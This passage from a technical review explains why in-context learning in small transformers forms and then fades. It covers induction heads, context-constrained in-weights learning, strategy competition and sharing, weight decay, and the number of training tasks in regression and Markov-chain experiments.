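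The theory also leaves open the case Singh and colleagues studied, in which both strategies can reach perfect accuracy. In this case, Chan, Chen and colleagues found that ICL on Omniglot, with two images in the context, weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared completely. On the artificial classes, with one item in the context, it did not fade at all. This exception fits the idea that soft attention causes the fading, because a network with only one label in its context does not have to search for the right label and cannot mix a wrong one into its answer. *Strategy Coopetition* offers further support, reporting that ICL persisted when the matching image in the context was identical to the query.

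### Is in-context learning the more efficient solution?

When Singh and colleagues increased weight decay (L2 regularisation) on the whole network, ICL declined more slowly, and with enough weight decay it did not decline during their runs. The little IWL that had appeared faded instead. Varma and colleagues suggested that circuit efficiency explains this. An induction head uses the same weights for every character, while each stored label adds to the weight norm. With enough characters, ICL should produce the same logits with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay should favour it.

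The suggestion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Singh and colleagues also concluded that ICL is the solution with the lower norm, but they inferred this from its survival under regularisation, which is what norm efficiency is supposed to explain. Nobody in this exchange measured how much norm each circuit needs. The slower decline with more characters is consistent with the suggestion, but those runs had no weight decay, so norm efficiency should not have determined their outcome. Penalising the MLP layers alone is not conclusive either, because it discourages the network from storing labels whatever their share of the total norm.

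Efficiency theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay should not affect which circuit wins. ICL became transient again at strengths above 0.0001, but this does not contradict the prediction, because IWL never rose above zero in those runs and so had not won. The penalty was probably too strong for either strategy to work well, much as in the modular addition runs that lost their fit to the training set.

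The runs without regularisation pose a more serious difficulty. ICL faded in them, but if it is the more efficient circuit, the additional tendency that Varma and colleagues use to explain grokking without weight decay should have helped it last.

One possible explanation is that which circuit is more efficient depends on how large the logits are. ICL may need little parameter norm to reach moderate confidence but be unable to reach very high confidence because of soft attention, whereas IWL, which stores labels in the weights, may need more norm at first but have no such limit. Weight decay keeps the logits small, which favours ICL. Without it, the logits can keep growing until IWL is more efficient. The higher training loss that Singh and colleagues saw under regularisation is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation would conflict with the circuit efficiency theorem's assumption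 that the norms of the two circuits grow with their logits at the same rate.

### Grokking in reverse, or a different process

The transience of ICL resembles grokking in that a mechanism that forms slowly replaces one that forms quickly. But in grokking with weight decay, the penalty on the weights causes the switch after the training loss has flattened out. ICL fades while the training loss is still falling, even without weight decay, and adding weight decay can stop the fading. ICL therefore more likely fades because the mechanism that replaces it predicts the training labels better.

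Ungrokking seems a closer match, since it also involves a network abandoning a general rule for stored answers. But Varma and colleagues produced it by shrinking the dataset under weight decay, whereas ICL fades even when the supply of new sequences stays the same. The stored labels also differ from memorised sums. A network that has memorised part of an addition table fails on the remaining pairs, but one that has learned which label belongs to a character can recognise that character in sequences it has never seen. It fails only when the character is new or its label changes. The switch to IWL therefore doesn't hurt performance on the training task, and the network loses an ability that only the researchers' test sequences require.

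ICL might still have a real counterpart of ungrokking. If the efficiency account is right, then below some critical number of characters, stored labels should take less norm than an induction head. A network that has kept its ICL under moderate weight decay should lose it when training continues on only a few of the characters, and the critical number should be roughly the same at different strengths of weight decay. Testing these predictions would test the efficiency account much more directly than the persistence of ICL with 1,600 characters does.

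## Shared parts: how the lasting strategy helps the fading one to form

In-context learning (ICL) is usually said to fade because a network gradually switches to input-output pairs memorised in its weights, as *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes it. But in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh and several colleagues from the 2023 study report that, in a small transformer, the strategy that takes over still needs the context and uses half of the same circuit as ICL. This strategy eventually displaces ICL, but it also seems to be why ICL forms quickly. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for rivals who also cooperate.

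### Four tests for three strategies

The experiment used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, a residual stream of width 64 and no MLP layers. The training data contained 12,800 handwritten characters, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had five items: an image and its label, another image and its label, and the query image. One of the two context images always showed the query character, and every character kept the same label throughout training.

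Suppose characters A, B and C have the labels 17, 42 and 88 in training. The table shows one sequence of each kind, with A as the query, and the answer each strategy produces.

| Sequence | Context | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A 17, B 42 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| ICL test | A 0, B 1 | 0 | guess | 17 |
| IWL test | B 42, C 88 | guess | guess | 17 |
| CIWL test | B 17, C 88 | guess | 17 | 17 |
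| Flip test | A 42, B 17 | 42 | 17 | 17 |

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) uses a stored association between A and 17, but only to select among the labels in the context. The flip test counts the copied label as correct, so a score of 1 means ICL dominates and a score of 0 means stored associations do. The flip test can't distinguish CIWL from pure IWL, but comparing results on the CIWL and IWL tests can, because the right label appears in the context only in the CIWL test.

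On every test except the IWL test, the researchers compared only the logits of the two context labels, so guessing gives 50%. ICL appeared first and dominated for a while. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance shifted towards CIWL. By the end, accuracy on the CIWL test was 98.7%, and the flip score had fallen to zero.

Pure IWL hardly developed. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test reached only 0.08%, about ten times the rate of guessing among 12,800 labels. The researchers traced this small amount of IWL to the direct path from the image to the output. The network could still tell the right label from a random one 62% of the time with every attention head removed. When they removed the direct path instead, accuracy on the CIWL test fell by only two percentage points, so CIWL depends little on that path.

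The hybrid makes sense given the data, because the right label is always one of the two in the context. The network only has to pick the one that goes with the query, rather than retrieve one label out of 12,800.

### The same second layer, a different first layer

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions to set how much attention each gets. Then it moves their values to the current position in those proportions.

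For ICL, the network uses the induction circuit described at the start of the report. In the sequence A 17, B 42, A, first-layer heads at the position of 17 attend to the image before it, so second-layer heads at the final image can match A and copy 17.

For CIWL, the second layer works almost as before, but first-layer heads at the label positions now attend to the label itself. The researchers believe that these heads convert the label into something like a typical image of its character, although they could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads then compare the query image with that typical image instead of the image next to the label. In the flip sequence A 42, B 17, they attend to 17 because the weights associate it with A, even though it appears next to B.

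The researchers call the result a skip-trigram, a rule that links a label, a later query and an answer, whatever comes between them. To check that the second-layer heads copy, they set how a head divided its attention between the right and wrong labels. For each head, the network's answer followed this division almost perfectly.

They then removed the first layer's contribution to one part of the computation at a time and left the rest intact.

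| What no longer receives the first layer's output | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| nothing (intact network) | 98.7% |
| the final output directly | 98.5% |
| query vectors in the second layer | 95.4% |
| value vectors in the second layer | 59.3% |
| key vectors in the second layer | 57.5% |

First-layer heads contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, but without them the second layer performs barely better than chance. This dependence is typical of an induction circuit but surprising for CIWL, because a one-layer transformer learned CIWL just as well. As expected, the one-layer transformer never learned ICL, which needs two layers. The two-layer network therefore built CIWL in a more complicated way than the task requires, apparently because it used a second layer that also served ICL.

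These findings complicate the earlier suggestion that stored labels win because they avoid soft attention. CIWL also picks its answer by attention, and its second-layer heads put only about 80% of their attention on the right label on average. Sharpening a head's attention improved its answers when it was the only one active, but often made the network worse when all the heads were active. The researchers suspect, on preliminary evidence, that the eight heads store the 12,800 associations jointly, in overlapping patterns, and that the apparent softness is part of how they encode them. But if CIWL also works with soft attention, its advantage must come from something else, perhaps from what the query has to match.

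### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Attention patterns suggest that the first layer drives the switch from ICL to CIWL. To test this, the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run.

The researchers first replaced every checkpoint's second layer and output matrix with those from the end of training. After the initial flat stretch, these combined networks behaved like the originals, with ICL rising and falling on nearly the same schedule. The second layer from a network that had completely switched to CIWL therefore performed ICL when it received input from a first layer from early in training.

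Then they did the reverse, keeping the first layer and the embedding from one checkpoint and taking the second layer from later ones. The combined network behaved as the original had at the earlier checkpoint. For example, if the first layer came from the period when the original used ICL, the combined network also used ICL.

In modular addition, Doshi and colleagues could remove the neurons of one circuit and leave the other working. Here, removing the second layer would destroy both strategies, so only the first-layer heads separate them. In the main run, heads 1, 4 and 7 attended to the previous token while ICL was present, and removing them from checkpoints in that period reduced ICL to chance.

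The two strategies also compete for attention in the first layer. Each head's attention at a given position adds up to 1, and at the label positions most of it goes either to the previous token or to the label itself, so more attention to one leaves less for the other. But this limit applies to each head separately, and eight heads could in principle divide the two jobs. The weight swaps show where the change happens but not why the network keeps no heads for ICL. The reason may simply be that both circuits give the same answers in training, so keeping the weaker one brings little benefit.

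### In-context learning forms faster when it is not the only option

If CIWL is the better strategy in the long run, why does ICL form at all? The shared second layer may explain it. To test this, the researchers trained networks on data that only ICL can solve, assigning labels to characters at random in every sequence so that stored associations were useless.

On such data, the loss stalled near log 2, or about 0.69, which *Strategy Coopetition* identifies as the loss from guessing between the two context labels. The network had learned that the answer was one of those labels but not which one. ICL had formed quickly on the ordinary data, where CIWL was also possible.

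The researchers then repeated the training with the second layer and output matrix fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary run, when CIWL had become dominant. This time the network learned ICL quickly, because only the first layer still had to form.

The borrowed second layer in this experiment came from a run that had gone through a period of ICL, so it might have been useful only because ICL had shaped it. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a network on sequences like those of the CIWL test, which ICL cannot solve, and borrowed the second layer from different points in that run. Weights from between about 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences into training allowed ICL to form, but earlier and later ones did not. The late weights had probably become too specialised for CIWL, because their training had never required matching one image with another.

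So a network that learns only CIWL passes through a stage in which its second layer also suits ICL. But the timing does not quite fit the claim that CIWL builds this layer first and ICL then uses it. In the ordinary run, ICL was established by about 3 million sequences, long before the second layer of the CIWL-only run became useful for ICL. The two runs used different data, so their timings may not be comparable. Still, it seems more likely that in ordinary training both strategies improve the second layer together from the start, and that ICL benefits because this layer would form slowly with ICL alone.

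*Strategy Coopetition* calls this "backwards hysteresis", since a later strategy affects an earlier one. The phrase is a little misleading, because CIWL is already developing slowly while ICL dominates, so nothing works backwards in time.

The researchers also took whole networks from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data. Networks from early in the run developed ICL for a time and then lost it. Networks from later in the run, where CIWL was complete, never developed ICL. This agrees with the starvation effect that Musat and colleagues found in their transformers. In their formula, the gradient for the induction head is zero if every query has a stored answer that is always right, at least in the limit of very confident recall.

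ICL therefore needs CIWL to be partly formed. *Strategy Coopetition* lists three conditions for a strategy to appear temporarily. The strategy must reduce the loss, lie close to the path towards the lasting strategy, and form faster than the lasting strategy.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, tested the condition about speed more directly. They also used two labelled characters and a query, but with only two possible labels. To measure how hard each strategy is to learn, they trained networks on data that strongly favoured that strategy and added up the loss over training. ICL had the lower total on the character task, while stored knowledge had the lower total on a second task, predicting points on a sine wave. In the mixed versions of both tasks, the strategy with the lower total generally came first.

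They then made storing easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. This reversed the order, so the networks relied on stored labels before they turned to the context. In these runs, 5% of the context labels were wrong and the true labels occasionally changed, so the later return to ICL does not carry over to the task with fixed labels. But the change in order fits the results of *Strategy Coopetition*, where ICL never dominated with 1,600 characters and did not appear at all when each character also had only five drawings.

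### Does blocking one strategy help the other?

*Strategy Coopetition* reports half of the blocking test proposed earlier for circuit competition. The researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which ruled out ICL, and trained on the ordinary data. CIWL developed on much the same schedule as it did without this restriction.

They ran this experiment to test whether CIWL needs an earlier period of ICL, and found that it does not. Blocking ICL also did not make CIWL form noticeably earlier, which suggests that ICL does not hold CIWL back strongly. It seems that CIWL helps ICL to form and later removes it, while ICL has little effect on CIWL. ICL may both help and hinder CIWL, with the effects cancelling out, but this experiment could not have detected that.

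Another blocking experiment tested whether ICL appears only because the random starting weights happen to be close to an ICL circuit. Singh and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2023, based on the "lottery ticket" idea that a randomly initialised network already contains subnetworks suited to a task. In the later work, the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with heads 1, 4 and 7 disabled from the beginning. ICL still appeared, slightly later, so other heads must have taken over its function. It also declined a bit more slowly. Across several sets of starting weights, the timing varied, but ICL still rose and then fell.

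### A loss function with shared parts

To see whether speed, sharing and competition are enough to produce a temporary strategy, the researchers built a model without any transformer in it. Gradient descent adjusts four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, whose correct values are $a^*$, $b^*$, $c^*$ and $d^*$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\Bigl(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\Bigr)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

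The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the table of all products that take one entry from each vector. If any vector is far from correct, the whole product is wrong, just as a circuit fails when one of its parts is missing.

The large bracket contains the loss of the ICL mechanism, and the factor after it is the loss of the CIWL mechanism. Their product is zero if either factor is zero, so one good mechanism is enough. The vectors $b$ and $c$ appear in both factors and represent the shared second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two possible uses of the first layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$ at once, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The offset $\mu$ makes ICL slightly worse than CIWL in the long run, because even a perfect ICL mechanism leaves its bracket at $\mu$ instead of zero.

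A reduced version shows how the terms interact. Let every vector be a single number with the correct value 1, and suppose that $b$ and $c$ have already reached it. With $\mu=\alpha=0.1$, the loss becomes

$$\bigl((1-a)^2+0.1\bigr)(1-d)^2+0.1\,a^2d^2$$

| State | $a$ | $d$ | Product of the two losses | Competition term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
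| ICL only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ grows first, ICL removes most of the loss, but the remaining 0.1 leaves a gradient for $d$. With $a$ at 1, the best value of $d$ is 0.5, where the competition term would balance a further gain in CIWL. But at $d=0.5$, ICL's accuracy matters less than before, and the competition term pushes $a$ down. A smaller $a$ allows a larger $d$, which pushes $a$ down further, until $a$ is 0 and $d$ is 1.

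In the full model, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 20 entries each and $d$ has 160, because longer vectors take longer to learn. The loss of the ICL mechanism dropped quickly and later rose again as $d$ developed. The same happened in most simulations with other seeds, but in some the vectors never left the initial plateau.

The model also showed an effect that its designers had not planned. When the ICL mechanism was nearly complete, the CIWL mechanism's loss rose briefly before falling again. The researchers then re-examined the transformer and found a similar small bump in its loss on the CIWL test. They speculate that the growth of ICL briefly sets CIWL back, but they do not fully understand the effect. The bump is modest support for competition in both directions, and its small size fits the finding that blocking ICL hardly changed how CIWL developed.

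The model has clear limits as evidence about real networks. The researchers set the long-run preference for CIWL by hand through $\mu$, so the model cannot explain where that preference comes from. The model also assumes that $b$ and $c$ have the same correct values for both mechanisms. Fully trained $b$ and $c$ would therefore always help ICL, whereas the second layer of the CIWL-only transformer stopped being useful after about 32 million sequences. To reproduce this, the model would need shared parts whose correct values are similar but not identical for the two mechanisms.

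### Training data on which in-context learning lasts

Under this model, making $\mu$ small enough could make ICL last. When $\mu$ is zero, a complete ICL mechanism brings the product to zero by itself. That leaves nothing to make $d$ grow, and the competition term pushes it towards zero. In the researchers' simulations with $\mu=0$, the faster mechanism won and stayed. In the reduced version above, even $\mu=0.01$ is small enough, since $d$ settles at about 0.09 and $a$ stays close to 1. ICL may therefore not need to be exactly as good as CIWL to survive, although that calculation keeps $b$ and $c$ fixed.

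A transformer has no $\mu$ to set to zero, so the researchers had to find out what made ICL worse and remove it from the data. They noticed that ICL has to match the query with whichever drawing is in the context, while CIWL matches it with a label that never changes. They therefore made the match perfect by using the same drawing for the query and its partner in the context. Each character still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so CIWL's task was as hard as before.

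On these data, ICL formed and did not fade. The small transformer's flip score rose to 1 and stayed there, with no need for weight decay or any other change to the training method. This result strongly supports the idea that ICL normally fades because it does the training task slightly worse. It also agrees with Chan, Chen and colleagues' finding that ICL fades once stored labels give the lower error.

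However, the skill that lasts could be narrower than ordinary ICL. A network that always sees identical images can succeed by checking for an exact match, without recognising two different drawings as the same character. If it failed to copy labels between different drawings, the new data would have preserved ICL partly by making it easier and less useful. Testing the network on different drawings at the end of such a run would settle this.

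Other changes to the data can speed up ICL without necessarily making it last. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition within the context made ICL emerge about four times as fast, measured on test sequences without repetition. Repeating items across training sequences made it emerge about twice as fast. With too much repetition, the networks learned strategies that did not generalise well. In the toy model's terms, such changes affect the speed of a mechanism, while identical drawings change $\mu$.

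A hybrid of stored associations and context labels does not have to be the final strategy either. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer transformer on items whose labels depended on which of three tasks was in force. The network had to infer the task from four labelled examples, and the query item itself was not among them. Accuracy rose in steps:

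1. At 30–40%, the network ignored the context and relied on its weights.
2. At about 75%, it combined the query with the labels in the context but ignored which item each label belonged to.
3. At 100%, it used the complete pairs of items and labels.

The middle stage resembles CIWL, but it can use the context labels differently. In a simplified version with two tasks, each query has two possible answers, and each label occurs only once within a task. If one of the two answers appears in the context next to another item, it must be wrong for the query. The network therefore uses the context labels to rule out an answer, whereas CIWL uses them to pick one. The hybrid is temporary here because it gets a quarter of the answers wrong, and only the complete pairs can correct them. In the character task, CIWL gets nearly every answer right, and nothing replaces it.

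### How far the results reach

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one very small design, a two-layer network without MLP layers. In this design, ICL emerged only when the network learned its own position encoding, and not with two other standard encodings. Larger networks do not have this restriction. When the researchers added MLP layers, the main experiment gave similar results, but with five drawings per character instead of 20, ICL faded and then returned. A strategy that looks final may therefore change again with more training, which is why the researchers based their main claims on the simpler networks.

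They repeated the experiment in the 12-layer transformer from the 2023 study, using the same drawing for the query and all three context images of its character. ICL again became dominant and showed no sign of declining. But fading takes much longer in the larger network, and in the comparison run with ordinary drawings, ICL had only partly faded when training ended. Identical drawings therefore at least delay the decline in a larger model, but they may not prevent it.

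The same caution applies to Ku and colleagues' finding that ICL remained dominant when context labels were always right and the stored labels never changed. They treat ICL as the converged network's strategy and suggest that the stored labels were too hard to learn. Their runs ended after 6.4 million sequences (50,000 steps of 128). In the small transformer of *Strategy Coopetition*, CIWL was still replacing ICL at that point, and ICL took about 20 million sequences to fade. Ku and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but a longer run might well have ended differently.

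## Number of training tasks: which in-context strategy wins

In the image task, in-context learning lasted longer when there were more labels to store. Related experiments give the network whole tasks to store instead of labels. Each training sequence comes from one of $K$ fixed tasks but isn't labelled with its task. A network with a memorising strategy identifies which of the $K$ tasks produced the sequence, then uses what it has stored about that task. A network with a generalising strategy infers the rule from the sequence alone, so it can also handle tasks that weren't in its training data.

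The memorising and generalising strategies both need the context, unlike pure in-weights learning. On the training tasks, a perfect memorising strategy always has the lower loss, because it uses the fact that only $K$ tasks are possible. Networks trained on enough tasks still generalise. This may be because the generalising circuit forms faster or because it is simpler. These explanations are hard to tell apart because complicated circuits also tend to form slowly.

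### Regression with a limited list of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. A task is a list of eight numbers, $w$. Each sequence contains up to 16 inputs $x$ with targets $y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$, and the network predicts each target from the pairs before it. The training sequences used only $K$ tasks, drawn beforehand from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but every sequence had new inputs and noise.

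The advantage of regression is that the best version of each strategy has an exact formula. The best memorising predictor estimates $w$ as an average of the stored tasks,

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the pairs so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits a line to the pairs with a penalty on large values of $w$.

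In a one-dimensional example, the two stored tasks are $w=2$ and $w=-1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first pair is $x=1$, $y=1.5$. The stored tasks' predictions miss $y$ by 0.5 and 2.5, so their weights are in the ratio $e^{12}$, about 160,000 to 1, and the memorising estimate is almost exactly 2. Ridge regression gives $1.5/1.25 = 1.2$. If the sequence comes from the stored task $w=2$, the memorising estimate is already almost exactly right after one pair. If it comes from a new task with $w=1.4$, the ridge estimate approaches 1.4 as more pairs arrive, while the memorising estimate stays at 2.

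With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression and eventually solved new tasks about as well as it does. By that point, their training loss was higher than the memorising predictor's would have been.

To find a threshold in this gradual change, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task. When there were few tasks, more training pushed the networks towards memorising them, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and more training made the networks more like ridge regression. They infer that the change would be perfectly sharp with infinitely many sequences per task. This is closer to a phase transition in physics than most uses of the term are, though they varied the amount of training data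 only about fourfold in these comparisons.

A smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below that threshold, it typically approached ridge regression first and then moved away. The step at which it came closest grew as $K^{0.47}$ up to 1,024 tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks should have delayed that step by a factor of only about 1.9. But above the threshold, the network kept approaching ridge regression throughout training, even when the researchers trained it four times as long. Insufficient training therefore does not easily explain the threshold, though it remains possible because the learning rate fell towards the end of every run and may have stopped a slow change.

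Model size and weight decay both changed the threshold. More layers or greater width raised it in the small transformer, while greater width had no effect in the larger one. The researchers suspect that only the small transformer lacked capacity. Blurred memory does not explain the generalisation. The researchers built a memorising predictor that treats each stored task as a blurred region instead of a single point, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

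Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay should not affect which circuit wins, but their prediction concerns two circuits that fit the training set equally well. Here the memorising strategy has the lower loss, and the strength of weight decay determines how much extra parameter norm that lower loss can offset.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

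Regression has two predictors to compare. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found four in a task built from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain in the task has ten states and is defined by a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities. The researchers randomly generated between 4 and 2,048 chains, drew sequences of 512 states from them, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state.

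The four algorithms differ in what they count in the sequence and in whether they compare the counts with stored chains.

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (memorising) | finds stored chains with similar state frequencies and uses their tables | finds stored chains with similar transitions and uses their tables |
| Inference (generalising) | predicts each state as often as it has appeared | predicts what has usually followed the current state |

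Suppose state 3 has occurred 20 times before, and state 7 followed it 12 times. If the current state is 3, pair inference gives state 7 a probability of $(1+12)/(10+20)$, or about 0.43. The extra 1 and 10 keep the estimate away from zero or one when there is little data. Single-state inference ignores the current state and uses the overall frequency of state 7.

Pair retrieval needs less context than pair inference because telling 64 equally likely chains apart takes only 6 bits of information, whereas inferring a new table requires estimating 90 independent probabilities. Retrieval therefore does better on the training chains. It does worse on a new chain, whose table is not among the stored ones.

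Park and colleagues used two tests to see which algorithm a network resembled. In the first, they shuffled the states in a sequence, which destroys the information about pairs but preserves the single-state counts. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables.

For a finer picture, they wrote the network's predictions as a blend of the four algorithms,

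$$p_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_a w_a\,p_a, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

and chose the weights $w_a$ that gave the closest match. The fit was almost perfect. It also passed a harder check, because weights fitted only on training chains predicted how the network's performance on new chains rose and fell during training.

Networks trained on few chains ended with retrieval, and those trained on many ended with inference. With intermediate numbers of chains, the strategy changed during training. With 64 chains, the network moved from single-state inference to pair inference, and after about 1,000 steps pair retrieval slowly took over. During this last change, predictions on new chains got worse while the loss on training chains kept falling smoothly. The order was different with 128 chains and a learned position encoding, where single-state retrieval dominated for a long time before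 either pair-based algorithm appeared.

Park and colleagues argue that in-context learning is transient because pair retrieval fits the training chains better than pair inference but takes longer to develop, since it has to store every chain's table. Pair inference can therefore dominate first, and pair retrieval then gains weight as its stored tables improve. As evidence, they reconstructed training tables from the MLP neurons after the network had returned to retrieval, which they could not do while it was using pair inference.

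Greater width favoured retrieval. A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains, 16 times as many, before pair inference appeared. Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval forms faster in wider networks, because they see no reason a wider network would be unable to perform pair inference. This is plausible, but extra room for storing tables would have the same effect. Smaller tables also favoured retrieval. With two states instead of ten, pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

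A blend that matches the outputs does not prove that the network contains four circuits, because one circuit whose predictions gradually changed could produce the same blend weights. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires examining the network's internal computations.

### A race decided near 94 chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examined the inside of a similar two-layer transformer by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed four sparse circuits, one for each algorithm. Networks restricted to slightly modified versions of these circuits kept much of their performance.

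Pair inference uses an induction head that averages over all the states that have followed the current one. In pair retrieval, the second attention layer averages information about pairs over the whole sequence to form a "task vector" that identifies the chain. The last MLP layer uses this vector to produce the chain's transition probabilities. When the researchers took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it into another's, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities.

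In both circuits, the first layer attends to the previous state. They differ in the second layer, which either searches for matches or averages over everything. In the image task, the strategies instead shared the second layer, and the first layer switched. It thus seems common for strategies to share parts, but which parts they share depends on the task.

All the networks began with single-state inference. With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to single-state retrieval and then gradually to pair retrieval. With more chains, an induction head formed abruptly and the network generalised to new chains. To test the boundary, the researchers trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains. The induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

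They explain this sharp split by treating the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits:

$$\hat\pi = \theta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

As in Chan, Chen and colleagues' model, training gives a larger share to the circuit that predicts better. Each circuit's share also multiplies its gradient. At $\theta = 0.9$, the leading circuit's gradient is multiplied by 0.9 and the other's by 0.1. A small early lead can therefore grow until the other circuit hardly learns, even if it would eventually have predicted better.

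The competing circuits at this threshold are single-state retrieval and pair inference. More chains slow memorisation, but above the threshold the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains. If relative speed decides the outcome, changing the speed of either circuit should move the threshold, and the researchers tried changing each.

- They slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient on first-layer attention to the previous state. The threshold rose to about twice as many chains.
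- They sped up memorisation by feeding the identity of the chain directly into the last MLP layer. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Slowing the induction head provides better evidence than feeding in the identity of the chain. It changes neither what the network can compute nor how good or simple either solution is, so only the difference in speed can account for the shift. Feeding in the chain's identity also makes memorisation simpler and more accurate, so almost any theory would predict more memorisation. Along with Singh and colleagues' selective weight decay, the slowed induction head experiment is among the closest yet to the blocking test proposed earlier for circuit competition.

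Park and colleagues found that with more than 94 chains, a network that first develops an induction head can still switch to pair retrieval much later. They fitted the time this takes with the formula $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ is about 7,000. By that formula, ignoring a small correction, the switch takes 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Above 7,000 it should never happen.

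This upper threshold is extrapolated from finite training runs. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorises, is about 5,000. The researchers attribute the threshold to limited capacity, particularly the difficulty of turning a task vector back into a table. In a simplified model of the retrieval circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that does this conversion lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

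The same stripped-down model has no induction head, but it learned to predict new chains nearly optimally when its task vector had at least about 100 dimensions (one for each entry of the transition table) and the training data contained enough chains. This type of circuit can therefore memorise or generalise depending on the data, so finding a task vector in a network does not by itself show that the network has memorised its tasks.

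### How stored answers slow down copying

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had already worked out the mathematics of such a race for a simpler problem. The data consist of $K$ random items, each with one of two labels. Each sequence shows 100 labeled items, then repeats one without its label. The network can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights, so $K$ here counts labels to memorize, not whole tasks. A transformer with one attention layer and an MLP relied on memorized labels when $K$ was far below about 10,000, and on copying when $K$ was far above it.

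The theory assumes that attention does the copying, that the MLP does the storing, and that the network adds up their logits. While copying is still weak, it develops at a speed proportional to

$$\frac{c(t)}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the context and $c(t)$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. At the start, $c$ is 0.5. Once the stored labels have brought it down to 0.05, copying develops at a tenth of its original speed. The effect is one-sided at this stage, since weak copying barely reduces the loss and so does not slow the MLP. If the MLP finishes before copying has formed, copying never forms.

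With nothing stored, copying would take a time proportional to $N$. To find out how long storing takes, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately, and their measure of this time grew as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives the number of items at which the outcome should change:

$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

The measured exponent was 1.41 in transformers trained with different context lengths, so doubling the context raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. This prediction is impressive because the exponent came from MLPs that had no context. Lack of capacity cannot explain the threshold in these networks, because by Nguyen and Reddy's measure the MLP could memorise datasets of up to 50,000 items, about five times the number at which copying took over.

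The theory also explains the split between seeds. The time a network takes to learn to copy depends exponentially on the starting strength of the attention, so small differences in the starting weights become large differences in timing. In about 250 runs near the threshold, networks mostly learned to copy fairly early or not at all.

A race between separate circuits explains well which strategy appears, but less well which one lasts. In the simplified model, copying fades only if weight decay penalises the attention part more heavily than the MLP. Without that extra penalty, copying slows further memorisation and persists. Singh and colleagues' networks lost in-context learning without any weight decay, so something else must have caused the loss. The assumption that the circuits are independent is also wrong where the strategies share a layer, as in the image task.

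### Trading loss against complexity

The other explanation concerns the solutions. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a version of Raventós and colleagues' regression problem. With very few tasks, the networks approached the memorising predictor directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

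Carroll and colleagues compare this with Bayesian statistics, where the data assign a probability, called the posterior, to every region of weight space. The region around a solution has a high posterior probability if the quantity

$$nL + \lambda\log n$$

is low. Here $n$ is the number of data samples, $L$ is the solution's average loss, and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. The coefficient is a kind of effective parameter count. It is low if many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, so that the solution takes up a lot of room in weight space.

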